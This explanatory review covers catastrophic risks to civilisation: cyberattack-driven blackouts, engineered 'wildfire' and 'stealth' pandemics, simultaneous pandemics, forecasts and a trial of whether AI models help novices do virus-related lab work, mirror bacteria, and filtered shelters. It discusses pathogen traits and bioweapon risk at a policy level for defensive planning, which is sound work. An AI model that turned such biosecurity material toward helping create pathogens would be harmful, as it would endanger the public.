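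On average, the last dollar spent on the preparations in Model 2 does only a twentieth as much good as a dollar spent on AGI safety. This is compatible with the 50 per cent result because the estimate for AGI safety covers a much wider range, including a small chance of an enormous benefit, which raises its average. Someone who wants to do the most expected good would go by the average and stop funding the preparations before the 50 millionth dollar.

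Denkenberger and colleagues expect model uncertainty to lower their percentages, which reflect doubt about the inputs but not about the model itself. For instance, the assumption about diminishing returns might be wrong, as might the model of AGI safety, which they adapted from other people's work. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the model is badly wrong, and in that case the two options are equally likely to be better, the 88 per cent falls to 0.7 × 88 + 0.3 × 50 ≈ 77 per cent. The same calculation leaves the 50 per cent unchanged. It would fall only if the model's errors tended to favour the preparations.

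There are reasons to suspect that some do. Denkenberger works for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which had done nearly all the direct work on these preparations, and the poll respondents had just heard a presentation on the subject. The researchers also knew of no numerical estimate of the chance of a global cyberattack or a pandemic that halts industry, so the annual risk is largely a matter of judgement. The case for spending the first few million dollars is much stronger, because the researchers could reverse that result only by setting seven inputs in Model 1, or four in Model 2, to pessimistic values at once.

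### Preparing for a loss of industry

Preventing the blackout would be best, but it is expensive. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that protecting the world's grids against solar storms and nuclear explosions would cost around $100 billion, and protection against cyberattacks would cost more. There is also little incentive to pay for it. The US National Academies observe that customers often prepare for short outages, but long ones require much more costly preparation and planning across the whole system.

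A backup radio network would be far cheaper, at about $5 million. The proposal is to buy 10 large shortwave stations, which can transmit across oceans, and 4,000 small receivers, all with their own power supplies. About 80 per cent of the world's population would live within 40 kilometres of a receiver, about a day's travel without a vehicle. The first broadcasts would tell people that a plan exists and how to find safe water, food and shelter. Each receiver needs a laptop and a printer to produce written instructions, so after a worm attack the network would work only if someone had kept those laptops offline.

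Mulhall and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 27 million vital workers, who would need 33 million high-grade respirators for the first three months of a pandemic. These are reusable masks or powered hoods, since ordinary disposable masks may not protect people indoors against a virus as contagious as measles. Hospitals, the armed forces and the national stockpile hold about 1.5 million. Shops, manufacturers and private workplaces bring the total to 7.1 million, but most of these are in workplaces, and the workplace estimate relies on a survey published in 2005. The national stockpile would probably cover the workers needed to make and deliver more respirators, so it would make sense to protect those workers first.

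Other measures could reduce the number of respirators needed. Employers could clean the air with filters and ultraviolet light, train staff to cover one another's jobs, and house key workers on site. Housing a team together keeps infection out, but if one case gets in, the whole team may fall ill. Many vital workers are poorly paid and have no sick leave, which gives them a reason to come to work while infectious.

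If industry stopped anyway, people would have to farm with simple technology. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest growing more beans and peas, which add nitrogen to the soil, using wood ash as fertiliser, and converting cars into carts for cattle or horses to pull. Governments could also move people from cities to the countryside to be closer to food and help with the harvest. This would suit the aftermath of a worm, when people are healthy, but during a pandemic it could spread the disease to farming areas. Many of these ideas are untested, and the researchers recommend trying the instructions on people with no farming experience.

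Wood could also replace some of the missing fuel. Heating it with too little air to burn completely produces wood gas, which can run engines. An earlier version of the essential-workers study, *Developing back-up plans to protect vital sectors in catastrophic pandemics*, proposes using it for farm machinery, transport and generators. Even a few working tractors and water lorries would make a large difference, but somebody would have to decide who gets the fuel, which Mulhall and colleagues list as an unanswered question.

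## Worst-case engineered pandemics

An engineered pandemic would start with the accidental or deliberate release of a pathogen made or altered in a laboratory. In *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023) describe two ways such a pandemic could bring down society. In a "wildfire" pandemic, the disease is so visibly deadly that essential workers die or stay at home, and food, water, power and policing fail. In a "stealth" pandemic, the infection causes few symptoms at first and reaches most of humanity before anyone sees the harm.

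### The wildfire pandemic

Gopal and colleagues define a wildfire pathogen as one that kills more than 20 per cent of known cases and has an R0 above 5.5. They base the R0 threshold on the Omicron variant of COVID-19, which eventually spread despite China's lockdowns and had, by their estimate, an R0 of 4 to 5.5. Studies they cite suggest that the usual precautions, such as masks and distancing, cut transmission by 62 to 77 per cent. If R0 is 5.5, that leaves R between about 1.3 and 2.1, so the disease keeps spreading even when people take these precautions. For the original COVID-19 virus, with an R0 of about 2.8, the same precautions leave R between 0.6 and 1.1.

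The fatality threshold is more of a guess. Nobody knows how deadly a disease has to be before essential workers refuse to go to work, and Gopal and colleagues list this as an open question. Fear could keep workers home even while cases are falling, if they keep seeing stories of people who brought the infection home to their families.

If everyone on Earth caught a disease that killed 20 per cent of those infected, about 1.6 billion people would die and 6.4 billion would survive the infection. Collapse in this scenario therefore depends heavily on what happens to essential services. Gopal and colleagues write that losing the workers who make and distribute industrial fertiliser would by itself cause 3 billion people to starve. Denkenberger and colleagues argue that even pre-industrial harvests could feed everyone. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless much of the food never reaches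 the people who need it.

Vaccines would probably come too late. Omicron infected about half of Europeans and a quarter of North Americans within 100 days of scientists sequencing it, while the US government aims to make a new vaccine widely available in 130 days. A deliberate release could also begin in several places at once, leaving even less time.

Gopal and colleagues would instead give essential workers protective equipment they would trust with their lives. Everyone else could then stay at home until there was enough equipment for them too, or until the virus had died out locally. The equipment would blow sterilised air around the wearer's face, keep out at least 99.97 per cent of infectious particles and need no individual fitting. At the target price of about $200 per person per year, equipping the 27 million vital workers whom Mulhall and colleagues count in the United States would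 cost about $5.4 billion a year. Existing powered hoods are expensive, noisy and often uncomfortable, so someone would first have to develop a better one.

Mulhall and colleagues also count reusable tight-fitting masks as high-grade respirators. Gopal and colleagues are more sceptical of these masks. They argue that most users would get less than a tenfold reduction in risk without individual fitting, which is impractical for millions of people. If Gopal and colleagues are right, the US stockpile is even further from adequate than it appears from Mulhall and colleagues' figures.

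Gopal and colleagues would give the first protective equipment to people who provide food, water, power and policing, and to those who make more equipment. People who repair machinery and make spare parts come next. Doctors and nurses come later, because most of the population could survive for a while without hospitals but not without water. They acknowledge that this ordering may make other workers less willing to take risks, since nobody would be there to treat them. They also want employers to redesign jobs so that people can work alone, because those who share no air with others need no equipment.

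### The stealth pandemic

A stealth pathogen need not be as contagious as a wildfire one, because people take no precautions against a disease they don't know about. Its harm would appear only years later, when most essential workers might already be infected. Gopal and colleagues know of no natural pathogen that infects most people within a decade and then kills or disables a large share of them.

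People need to know when to put on protective equipment, so the defence has to start with detection. Laboratories would sequence all the genetic material in sewage from aircraft and travel hubs, and look for any sequence that was becoming steadily more common. They wouldn't need a list of known threats, because the genetic material of anything spreading around the world has to become more common.

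Growth alone would not show that the infection was dangerous. Gopal and colleagues propose a standing network of respected scientists and physicians who would study the sequence, give a preliminary verdict within days, and then find and examine infected people. They could agree quickly if the sequence showed clear signs of malicious engineering, but an ambiguous sequence would take longer and justify only a tentative warning.

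Persuading everyone else could be harder than detecting the pathogen. Nobody would be in hospital yet, and politicians would have to order costly measures against harm that might appear only after they had left office. Many people would think the warning was a conspiracy. Gopal and colleagues therefore favour measures that work whether or not people believe in the threat, especially better ventilation and germicidal lamps in public buildings. One kind of ultraviolet light can inactivate 90 per cent of airborne viruses within a minute at levels that North American workplace guidelines treat as safe.

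The delay would also give researchers at least a year to look for a treatment before the first severe illness. Even the prospect of a treatment would encourage people to get tested, since they have little reason to do so for a disease that nobody can treat.

Gopal and colleagues say that countries could prepare for both scenarios for a tiny fraction of their defence budgets. This claim seems more convincing for the wildfire pandemic, where the main task is to buy and distribute equipment. A country can also pay for a sewage-monitoring system, but people won't act on the results without public trust, which money can't buy.

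### Many pandemics at once

Turchin and colleagues argue that a single pandemic would be unlikely to kill everyone, but that many at the same time might. They call this a multipandemic. If N people are alive, and each of M independent pandemics kills a share P of them, the expected number of survivors is

N × (1 − P)ᴹ

Ten pandemics that each killed half of everyone would leave 1 person in 1,024 (2¹⁰). The table applies the formula to a population of 10 billion, the number Turchin and colleagues use.

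| Number of pandemics | Share each one kills | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 9.8 million |
| 20 | 50% | 9,500 |
| 33 | 50% | 1 |
| 7 | 90% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1% (like the 1918 influenza) | 3.7 billion |
| 1,000 | 1% | 430,000 |

Turchin and colleagues treat 20 pandemics with 50 per cent mortality each as enough for extinction. They assume that about 10,000 people would have to survive if the survivors were scattered and many were unfit, though 100 fertile people in one place might be able to continue the species.

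The formula works only if surviving one pandemic has no bearing on a person's chance of surviving the next. There are several reasons to doubt this.

If two of the diseases are related, people who recover from one may be partly immune to the other, so the second kills fewer people than the formula predicts. Diseases that spread by the same route also compete for the same hosts. Turchin and colleagues would count two pandemics as different only if they spread differently. They list about ten main routes, though they think other differences could allow 20 to 40 distinct pandemics.

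People also change their behaviour, and distancing works against many diseases at once. Gopal and colleagues note that it helped nearly halt the spread of every common human virus during COVID-19. A lockdown that cut all transmission by 70 per cent would stop every disease with an R0 below about 3.3, no matter how many were spreading.

Incomplete spread matters most for extinction, because each pandemic is likely to miss the same remote or isolated people. Suppose 1 per cent of the 10 billion people are out of reach of all the diseases, and each pandemic alone would still kill half of the original population on average. Ten pandemics would then leave about 109 million people, rather than the 9.8 million predicted by the formula. After 33 pandemics, 100 million people would still be alive, rather than one.

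Some interactions between diseases would make them deadlier than if they acted independently. One infection can leave people too weak to survive the next, and doctors facing several new diseases at once would struggle to tell them apart. Turchin and colleagues consider their model a best case because it omits these effects. That may be reasonable for deaths among people the diseases reach. But these effects don't harm people whom none of the diseases reaches, so the model is probably too pessimistic about extinction.

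The closest historical case is the arrival of several European diseases in the Americas after 1492. By some estimates about 90 per cent of the population died, though some historians attribute more of the decline to war and migration. Those diseases were already common elsewhere. Some of the forecasters discussed below pointed out that, because the world is now so connected, a disaster on this scale would need a pathogen new to nearly everyone.

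### The comparison with computer viruses

Turchin and colleagues base their expectation of many simultaneous pandemics on the history of computer viruses. The first one outside a laboratory appeared in 1981. There were several tens by 1990, thousands by 1992 and 17 million by 2012. They argue that the number grew because millions of people came to own computers and could write viruses at home, and that biotechnology might follow the same pattern if a cheap machine for making organisms became just as common. They compare biotechnology in 2017 to computing in 1979, and from this they estimate 2025 as the earliest date for such a multipandemic.

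The growth rate is somewhat overstated. Growth from one virus in 1981 to 17 million in 2012 is about 200-fold per decade, not the thousandfold claimed. More importantly, these are counts of different programs, many of them minor variants, rather than simultaneous epidemics. The same is true of the figure cited for 2015, a million new pieces of malware a day, which did not mean that many new outbreaks.

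The comparison also depends on pathogens becoming as easy to make as programs are to write. Turchin and colleagues cite the fall in the cost of reading a human genome, from $3 billion in 2000 to $1,000 in 2015. But reading DNA is much easier than making a working virus from it, and the price of sequencing is weak evidence of how many people have the laboratory skills. A careless amateur biologist might also be the first to die of the pathogen he made, whereas a programmer can test a computer virus at home without danger to himself.

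The analogy with computer viruses is more useful as a warning about defences. Computers were almost unprotected in the 1980s, and antivirus software became widespread only after the first epidemics. Turchin and colleagues fear the same delay in biology, where the first epidemic could do far more harm.

### Forecasts of engineered pandemics

Gopal and colleagues estimate the chance of a natural wildfire pandemic at between negligible and 0.1 per cent a year. Their estimates for human causes are much higher but conditional. If a state weapons programme were working with such a pathogen, the annual chance of an accidental pandemic would mostly be in the single-digit percentages. If instructions for making one were public and anyone could order DNA without checks, the annual chance of a deliberate release could range from low single-digit to low double-digit percentages.

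In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams reports unconditional forecasts from a 2022 tournament. Its participants included specialists in biological risk and superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events a year or so ahead. The table shows their median forecasts up to 2100. A catastrophe means that a disease kills at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

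| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

The superforecasters and biorisk experts disagree more about whether an engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill nearly everyone than about whether such a pandemic will happen. The superforecasters thought extinction was about 80 times less likely than catastrophe, while the experts thought it was only three times less likely. But just seven biorisk experts completed the final survey, and the organisers had recruited some participants for their interest in existential risk. The experts' forecasts of catastrophe and extinction are also hard to reconcile with their median forecast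 of zero biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050, though accidents and events after 2050 might explain part of the discrepancy.

Later forecasts take AI into account, but they concern much smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median estimate from 46 experts was a 0.3 per cent chance per year of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. This rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory problem-solving. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3 per cent at the lower rate and 14 per cent at the higher.

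Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025.

The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. They put the annual risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. In late 2026 the United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which drew "tempered praise from biosecurity experts", according to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of a *Science* article.

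*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar result for lone attackers. If AI gave another 10 per cent of science graduates the ability to make such a virus and helped them plan, the annual chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or about 1.4 million per additional epidemic. That death toll is several hundred times smaller than the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe.

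### The trial of novices

All these forecasts depend on how much AI helps people with real laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading AI models, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

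Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is very weak evidence, because with so few successes the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds.

Other results suggest AI helped slightly. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before failing. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. They had not originally planned this analysis, so it's weaker evidence than the main comparison. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

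The trial doesn't show that 5 per cent of novices could make a virus, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks. On the other hand, participants could work for only four hours a day, and 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse.

The results surprised most forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). The median forecast was 12 per cent success without AI and 27 per cent with it. Virologists were the furthest off, at 30 and 40 per cent. After seeing the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The middle half of the original estimates ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent.

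They said their median estimate would rise to 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial found 25 per cent success with AI and 5 per cent without. But they expected success with AI to be only 7 per cent in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030.

Those expectations may be too low. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, newer models might help novices considerably more, but finding out would take another trial.

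Even a large effect on novices would be only indirectly relevant to the wildfire and stealth scenarios. The trial tested whether people could follow known procedures, but somebody would first have to design a worst-case pathogen. Gopal and colleagues expect that to take a state programme or skilled researchers. Novices would become a danger mainly if those researchers published their findings.

### Killing most people and killing everyone

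80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* argues that advanced biotechnology could soon produce pandemics that kill more than half of humanity, and perhaps cause extinction. These outcomes are very different, because even a disease that killed 99.9 per cent of 8 billion people would leave 8 million alive, slightly fewer than live in Switzerland.

The last survivors are also the hardest to infect. In the simplest epidemic model, where everyone mixes at random and nobody takes precautions, the share s of people who are never infected satisfies

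s = e^(−R0 × (1 − s))

With an R0 of 5.5, about 0.4 per cent of people, or 33 million, would escape infection by chance. Even with an R0 of 10, about 360,000 would. Real populations don't mix at random, and people on remote islands or in isolated settlements have a much better chance of escaping infection than these figures imply. Some infected people would presumably survive as well.

The native rats of Christmas Island are a partial counterexample. Turchin and colleagues cite a study which found that a single disease wiped them out between 1898 and 1908. But the rats all lived on one island, and humans are far more spread out.

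A pandemic that left survivors could still lead to extinction if they were too scattered to find one another or could not feed themselves. The outcome therefore depends on how many people survive, who they are, and what they have with them.

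## Mirror bacteria and the sealed shelters proposed against them

Mirror bacteria are hypothetical bacteria whose molecules are mirror images of those in known life. If they existed and spread, they might infect people, animals and plants, and they could also live in soil and water without a host. The pandemics discussed so far pass from person to person, so people on a remote island can escape them by turning ships away. Mirror bacteria might still reach the island with a bird or an ocean current, so some designers have proposed sealed shelters with highly filtered air.

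### Molecular handedness

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Chemists call this property chirality. *Biological risk from the mirror world* gives the example of D-glucose, the form found in food, and its mirror image, L-glucose. People can taste L-glucose but can't digest it, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, because the body's enzymes fit only D-glucose.

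All known life builds its proteins from L-amino acids and its DNA from a D-sugar, and nobody knows why it isn't the other way round. In a mirror bacterium, every chiral molecule would have the opposite form. Its internal chemistry should work just as well, provided it could find usable food. Some nutrients, such as glycerol and ammonium, are achiral (identical to their mirror images), so both kinds of life could use them.

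Biologists used to see this mismatch as a safety feature. In their book *Regenesis*, George Church and Ed Regis imagined mirror life as a self-contained system that would not affect other organisms, according to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* (2026). Mirror cells might also be used to produce mirror proteins, which last longer in the body than ordinary ones and could make good drugs.

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should build a mirror cell (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Several of them had previously treated mirror organisms as a long-term goal, but changed their minds while preparing the 299-page technical report that accompanied the warning.

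### Why predators might not stop them

A population of bacteria grows when births outpace deaths. Cooper and Sweere (2026), who both contributed to the technical report, argue in *Microbial Primer* that mirror bacteria would escape most of the things that kill ordinary bacteria. The most common killers are bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, which couldn't multiply in a mirror bacterium because the cell couldn't read their genes. Single-celled predators would have trouble finding mirror bacteria by their chemical traces and couldn't digest most of what they swallowed.

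Mirror bacteria might multiply in the wild even if they grew slowly. Suppose, as an invented example, that the bacteria in a pond divide once a day on average and die at the same rate, and that viruses and predators cause 80 per cent of the deaths. Mirror bacteria that escaped both would die at a fifth of the usual rate. If they divided a third as often as their neighbours, their number would still double about every five days. If they divided only a sixth as often, they would die out.

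Cooper and Sweere expect mirror bacteria to adapt before natural predators could evolve to eat them. Any mirror bacterium that could use more of the food around it would have an advantage from the first day, whereas a predator would gain little from being able to digest mirror prey until that prey was plentiful. Dead mirror material would also persist. In one experiment, researchers could still detect mirror DNA in pond water after a year, whereas ordinary DNA lasted only a day.

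### Why immune systems might not stop them

The innate immune system, the body's first line of defence, has receptors that fit molecules found on many microbes. Nearly all of these molecules are chiral, so their mirror images would probably fit badly or not at all. White blood cells also rely on molecules fitting together to find, swallow and digest bacteria.

The adaptive immune system, which produces antibodies against a particular invader, is more flexible and could in principle recognise mirror molecules. But it usually needs a signal from the innate system before it acts. It also has to cut the invader's proteins into fragments and display them to other immune cells, and human enzymes would cut mirror proteins poorly.

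Cooper and Sweere compare the likely result to two rare genetic disorders, one that disables many of the innate receptors and one that prevents immune cells from displaying fragments. Both cause severe infections from early life and kill at least 40 per cent of patients despite aggressive treatment. Mirror bacteria would probably get past more defences than either disorder removes. Animals and plants also recognise microbes by chiral molecules, so they could be vulnerable too.

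The toxins and attachment proteins that ordinary pathogens use would probably not work in mirror form, which is a reason to expect a mirror bacterium to be a poor pathogen. Cooper and Sweere reply that it wouldn't need them, because it could enter the body through wounds and small breaks in the gut lining and do harm simply by growing to high numbers. James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, made the same argument to 80,000 Hours, but Sweere also works for the fund, so these are not independent opinions.

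### Doubts about food and immunity

The strongest objection to the ecological argument is that most sugars and amino acids in nature would have the wrong form for mirror bacteria to use as food, putting them at a disadvantage to every competitor. Cooper and Sweere agree that this would slow mirror bacteria down but think achiral nutrients would keep them alive. *E. coli* can grow on as little as 20 micrograms of a suitable carbon source per litre, and soil, fresh water and body tissues contain enough achiral nutrients in places. Some natural bacteria can live on L-glucose, the mirror image of ordinary glucose, so mirror bacteria might evolve to use ordinary sugars.

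This shows that mirror bacteria could grow somewhere, but not that they would multiply faster than they die in most soils or seas. It's also unknown whether the many ordinary molecules around the bacteria would be toxic to them. Researchers can study both questions without making a mirror bacterium, because an ordinary bacterium surrounded by mirror nutrients faces the same problem in reverse.

The immune system might also do better than the warning suggests. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2026) points out that the anthrax bacterium has a capsule made of a D-amino acid. A vaccine based on this capsule produced antibodies in mice, and these helped immune cells swallow the bacteria. So the immune system can recognise at least some mirror molecules. But Imperiale and Casadevall, who did not help write the 2024 warning, doubt that people could rely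 on this kind of response to survive.

The remaining defences would help more if any one of them could clear an infection alone than if all of them had to work in sequence. If three defences each still worked 20 per cent of the time, the body would clear the infection 49 per cent of the time in the first case and less than 1 per cent of the time in the second. Real immunity includes both arrangements, and Cooper and Sweere say the combined effect is difficult to model.

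Imperiale and Casadevall also raise the possibility that mirror microbes already exist. Biologists can't grow an estimated 99 per cent of microbes in the laboratory, and some might fail to grow because they need mirror nutrients. If so, the rest of the biosphere may already be able to cope with mirror life. There is no evidence that such microbes exist, and the usual view is that Earth has no mirror life.

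The argument that mirror bacteria would escape viruses and many immune defences seems strong, because it rests on decades of experiments with mirror molecules. The argument that they would spread around the world and kill most plants and animals is much weaker, because it depends on growth rates that nobody has measured. The case for not making them doesn't require certainty that they would spread this way, since the damage could be irreversible.

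### Treatment and containment

Antibiotics that are achiral or contain both mirror forms should still work against mirror bacteria, and chemists could make mirror versions of others. Mirror bacteria couldn't pick up resistance genes from ordinary bacteria, so they would have to evolve resistance themselves. But antibiotics normally work alongside the immune system, and infections can kill people with severely weakened immunity even when they receive effective drugs. If mirror bacteria evade immunity as broadly as Cooper and Sweere expect, every patient would face that risk.

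Antibiotics can't protect a forest or a crop-growing region. Biologists might one day build mirror phages to attack the bacteria, and these might clear a pond or a greenhouse, but a specialised predator usually runs short of prey before it has killed them all. Cooper and Sweere consider it essentially impossible to remove mirror bacteria from the wider environment.

This is also their main reason for rejecting high-security laboratories as a solution. One study found about 70 cases between 1975 and 2016 in which human activity exposed people to high-risk pathogens, mostly by accident. Laboratories can usually contain the consequences of such an accident, but a single escape of mirror bacteria might be permanent. Making the bacteria depend on nutrients that don't exist in nature would guard against accidents, but not against someone who deliberately removed the safeguard.

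### Timing and policy

Two of the *Science* authors wrote in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria could be possible within 10 to 30 years. Smith told 80,000 Hours that people put the cost at $500 million to $1 billion. Most terrorists could not afford that, but many governments and some companies could. These estimates are uncertain because nobody has yet built a living cell from scratch, whether mirror or natural.

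Many meetings have followed the warning. Imperiale and Casadevall list a workshop at the US National Academies and a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, both in 2025, and a British government review in 2026. As far as they know, the consensus was that the risks of mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits. According to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news summary from kz24.news, the United Nations Secretary-General's scientific advisers also warned in 2026 of potentially catastrophic consequences. It also reports that in July RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life, and that a conference in Singapore discussed the subject on 28 September.

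None of these steps is a binding ban. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, Cara (2026) reports that some scientists want a ban or at least heavy restrictions. The Straits Times article calls for global rules, limits on work aimed at mirror life, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. According to kz24.news, *The Economist* has also suggested limiting AI systems that could help with such research.

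The rules would have to leave room for useful work on mirror molecules, which can't reproduce. Imperiale and Casadevall apply three tests to risky research: whether it addresses an important problem, whether suitable experts have weighed its risks and benefits, and whether researchers can minimise the risks. They conclude that most work on mirror molecules passes but making mirror organisms fails. It is hard to decide when work on molecules has come too close to work on a mirror cell. Ireland (2026) writes in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that prevention is proving harder than one might think, even though nearly everyone agrees on the goal.

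Early detection would also be difficult. Ordinary DNA sequencing relies on natural enzymes, which probably couldn't read mirror DNA, so the sewage monitoring that Gopal and colleagues propose for stealth pandemics might miss mirror bacteria entirely. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* (2026) proposes an optical test.

### From Fønix to an inflatable shelter

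Horn (2022), in *Fønix*, announced a project to design a refuge against engineered pandemics that could cause extinction. EA Sweden, an effective altruism organisation, supported the project. The team planned to collect and rank 100 ideas before choosing any. In a preliminary ranking of the first 17, isolated communities such as small islands scored 7.8, ordinary homes with sealed walls and cleaned air 7.0, an underground bunker 5.3 and a large sailboat −15.1.

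By December 2024 the project had settled on sealed rooms to protect people from mirror bacteria. Its designers thought other measures were better suited to wildfire pandemics and stealth pandemics. They had also concluded that a mirror-bacteria catastrophe would probably unfold slowly. If so, people would not need to live in the shelters beforehand, and governments could wait for a clear threat before mass-producing them, as long as the plans were ready.

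The shelter is an inflatable plastic room similar to those used by "bubble hotels". A fan draws outside air through several high-grade filters in a row and keeps the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so air flows out through any small hole. Strong gusts can exceed that pressure and push bacteria in, so the designers would put the shelter inside a garage, barn or warehouse. People would enter through an airlock filled with hydrogen peroxide vapour, which laboratories already use to protect germ-free animals from contamination.

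### How much filtration a shelter needs

Engineers measure filtration in "logs". One log removes 90 per cent of particles, two logs remove 99 per cent, and each further log cuts the remainder by another factor of ten. The number of logs that a shelter needs is

L = log₁₀(C × V × T ÷ m)

where C is the number of bacteria per cubic metre of outside air, V is the volume of air taken in per day, T is the length of the stay in days, and m is the average number of bacteria that the occupants will accept getting in over the whole stay. When m is small, it is roughly the chance that even one gets in.

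The designers set C at 10 million per cubic metre, the highest concentration of ordinary microbes recorded in dust storms. Four people need at most about 80 cubic metres of air a day, which the designers doubled to 160 for safety. They assumed that a single bacterium could kill everyone inside and accepted a 1 per cent chance of this in a year, so m is 0.01. In a year, the shelter takes in 160 × 365 = 58,400 cubic metres of air, containing about 5.8 × 10¹¹ bacteria. Dividing by 0.01 gives 5.8 × 10¹³, or 13.8 logs, which the designers rounded up to 14.

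The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Case | Logs needed |
|---|---|
| Four people for a year, as above | 13.8 |
| Six people for five years | 14.6 |
| Outside air with 10,000 bacteria per cubic metre | 10.8 |
| 100 bacteria may get in during the year | 9.8 |
| One person outdoors for an hour | 9.2 |

A larger group or a longer stay makes little difference. The outside concentration of mirror bacteria and the harmful dose matter far more, but both are unknown. The bacteria might become unusually common because few organisms would eat them, or stay rare because they grew slowly. The assumption that one bacterium is enough to cause harm is deliberately cautious.

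Filters can probably come close to what is needed. A single filter that stops 99.95 per cent of particles provides 3.3 logs, so five in a row would in theory provide more than 16. In practice, later filters may do worse because they receive the particles that are hardest to catch. The Los Alamos laboratory, which was worried about plutonium dust, tested such filters in a row and found 12 logs on average and 10 at worst. In the designers' scenario, 12 logs would leave a 44 per cent chance of at least one bacterium getting in during the year. With 10 logs, about 58 would get in. The designers are fairly confident that filters can be made to reach 14 logs, but the Los Alamos results don't demonstrate this.

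The evidence on leaks is weaker. The designers calculated that a particle has practically no chance of drifting in through a hole half a millimetre wide against the outward flow of air, and a cleanroom engineer agreed. However, the designers found no experiments that tested raised pressure at the required level of protection.

### The estimate of $10,000 per person

The designers estimate that materials for a year's protection would cost less than $10,000 per person, or about $1 million for 100 people, assuming six people in each shelter.

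| Item | Cost for six people |
|---|---|
| Filters and ducts | $3,900 |
| Plastic bubble | $10,300 |
| Water steriliser | $4,000 |
| Waste system | $2,000 |
| Power supply | $12,000 |
| Food for a year | $7,200 |
| Protective suit | $2,000 |
| Hydrogen peroxide generator | $5,000 |
| Total | $46,400 |

This comes to $7,733 each, excluding labour, design, the building around the bubble, a well, furniture and lighting. It includes only one suit for six people and apparently no spare parts. The power supply is costed for a sunny place where nobody needs air conditioning.

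The planned retail price was $39,000 for the first four items, which cost $20,200 in materials. At that price the total rises to $65,200, or about $10,900 for each of six occupants. With four occupants, it would be $15,700 each. That is still a low price for something that might keep a person alive, and a government could probably reduce it through mass production. Whether shelters are a cost-effective way to prevent extinction also depends on how likely the catastrophe is and whether the occupants could survive after leaving.

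### Living in a sealed shelter

The most serious objection is that the shelter protects people but not their crops and livestock. If mirror bacteria killed these, the occupants would depend on stored food. Each extra year would cost another $1,200 per person, and vitamins and fats deteriorate in storage. The designers suggest growing some plants indoors, mainly for vitamins. They aim to keep more people alive until somebody finds a way to live outside again, and don't expect people to stay inside until the bacteria disappear. But there is no clear plan for living outside if the bacteria are permanent.

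Water would also be hard to make safe. In the designers' worst case, surface water contains 100 million bacteria per millilitre. Even if heating killed all but one in 10 billion, 10 live bacteria would remain in every litre. The designers therefore recommend water from an old underground source that surface water takes a century or more to reach. A household without such a source would find this recommendation difficult to follow, and the estimate leaves out the cost of the well.

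People would also have to leave sometimes to fetch supplies or repair equipment. The best suit the designers found lets in one particle in 50,000, which is 4.7 logs of protection. In the worst case, a person wearing it would inhale more than 300 bacteria in an hour. The designers say an hour outdoors requires 7 logs, but at that level a person would still more likely than not inhale at least one bacterium. Meeting their own 1 per cent standard would take about 9 logs. The suit alone would meet that standard only if the outside air contained fewer than about 300 bacteria per cubic metre. The designers suggest adding sterilised tunnels and vehicles with small built-in shelters, which would make the system more complicated and expensive.

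Equipment failure may be a greater danger than the filters themselves. If the fan stops, the pressure drops and bacteria can get in through small holes. Critics point out that batteries fail, gaskets become brittle and plastic can tear, and that the factories making replacements need workers who are also at risk. Off-the-shelf parts and backup power would help for months, but it's much less clear that they would help for decades. The designers would count it as a success if 70 per cent of shelters worked. Separate shelters have an advantage because one leak kills a household rather than a whole community.

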